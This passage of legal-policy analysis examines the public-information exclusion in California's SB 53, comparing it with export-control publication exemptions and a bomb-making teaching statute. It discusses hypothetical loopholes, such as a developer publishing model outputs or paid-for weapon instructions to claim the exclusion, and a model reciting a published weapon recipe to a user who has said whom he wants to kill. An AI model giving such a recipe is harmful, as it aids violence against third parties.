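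Congress later made this distinction part of a criminal statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), it is an offence to teach people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used in a federal crime of violence, or knows that the student intends to use it that way. This applies even if a library has the same instructions.

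SB 53's exclusion has no corresponding limit. Suppose a user tells a model whom he wants to kill, and the model then recites a published weapon recipe. A human teacher who did this could go to prison, but the developer could claim the exclusion just as if the user had been a curious student. The difference is partly justified, because a developer seldom knows about an individual conversation, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to know or intend anything. Even so, the 1997 report is poor support for always excusing public information, because it supports excusing people who make information generally available, but only sometimes those who teach it to a particular person.

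### Whether publishing could defeat an AI law

An export official usually has to decide only whether the particular file an exporter wants to send has already been published. Under SB 53, a developer has to work out which risks come from information, find the public version of that information, and judge how similar it is to something the model might produce. The long use of the export exemption is therefore only weak evidence that the AI exclusion will be easy to apply.

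Publication also has a stronger effect under export law, because it can remove the item itself from control. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the export rules did not apply to a scientist who published research in breach of the conditions of an Energy Department grant, though other laws might punish the breach. By the same logic, a company that could not get a licence for a private Larkspur attack tool could post the tool online and let the foreign buyer download it. Few companies would want to, since they would be giving away the product and showing defenders how it works.

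China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft may make this manoeuvre harder. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, but open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests a company might still need permission to publish a listed technology for the first time.

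A developer can't escape SB 53 by publishing its model, because the published model would still be a foundation model. It would have a better chance if it published the model's answers. If an employee uploaded them to a website, the developer could claim that the website was now their source. The act leaves open whether the website would count as the source.

The company could avoid that dispute by paying people to write and publish the material. For exploits, this would hardly be worth the trouble. There are tens of thousands of flaws, and the company would have to predict which ones its model might be used to exploit. Even then, on the narrow reading, the exclusion wouldn't cover a model's use of a published exploit to attack hospitals. The tactic is more worrying for weapons, because one clear set of instructions might cover much of what a model would tell a user. A company that published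 such instructions would be taking a grave risk for a small legal advantage, and publication after an incident might come too late to count.

Banning the publication would be difficult, for the reasons in the 1997 report. A legislature could more easily disregard anything that a developer published itself or paid others to publish. Developers would remain free to publish, including to warn customers about flaws, but they could not cite those publications as proof that their models had added nothing.
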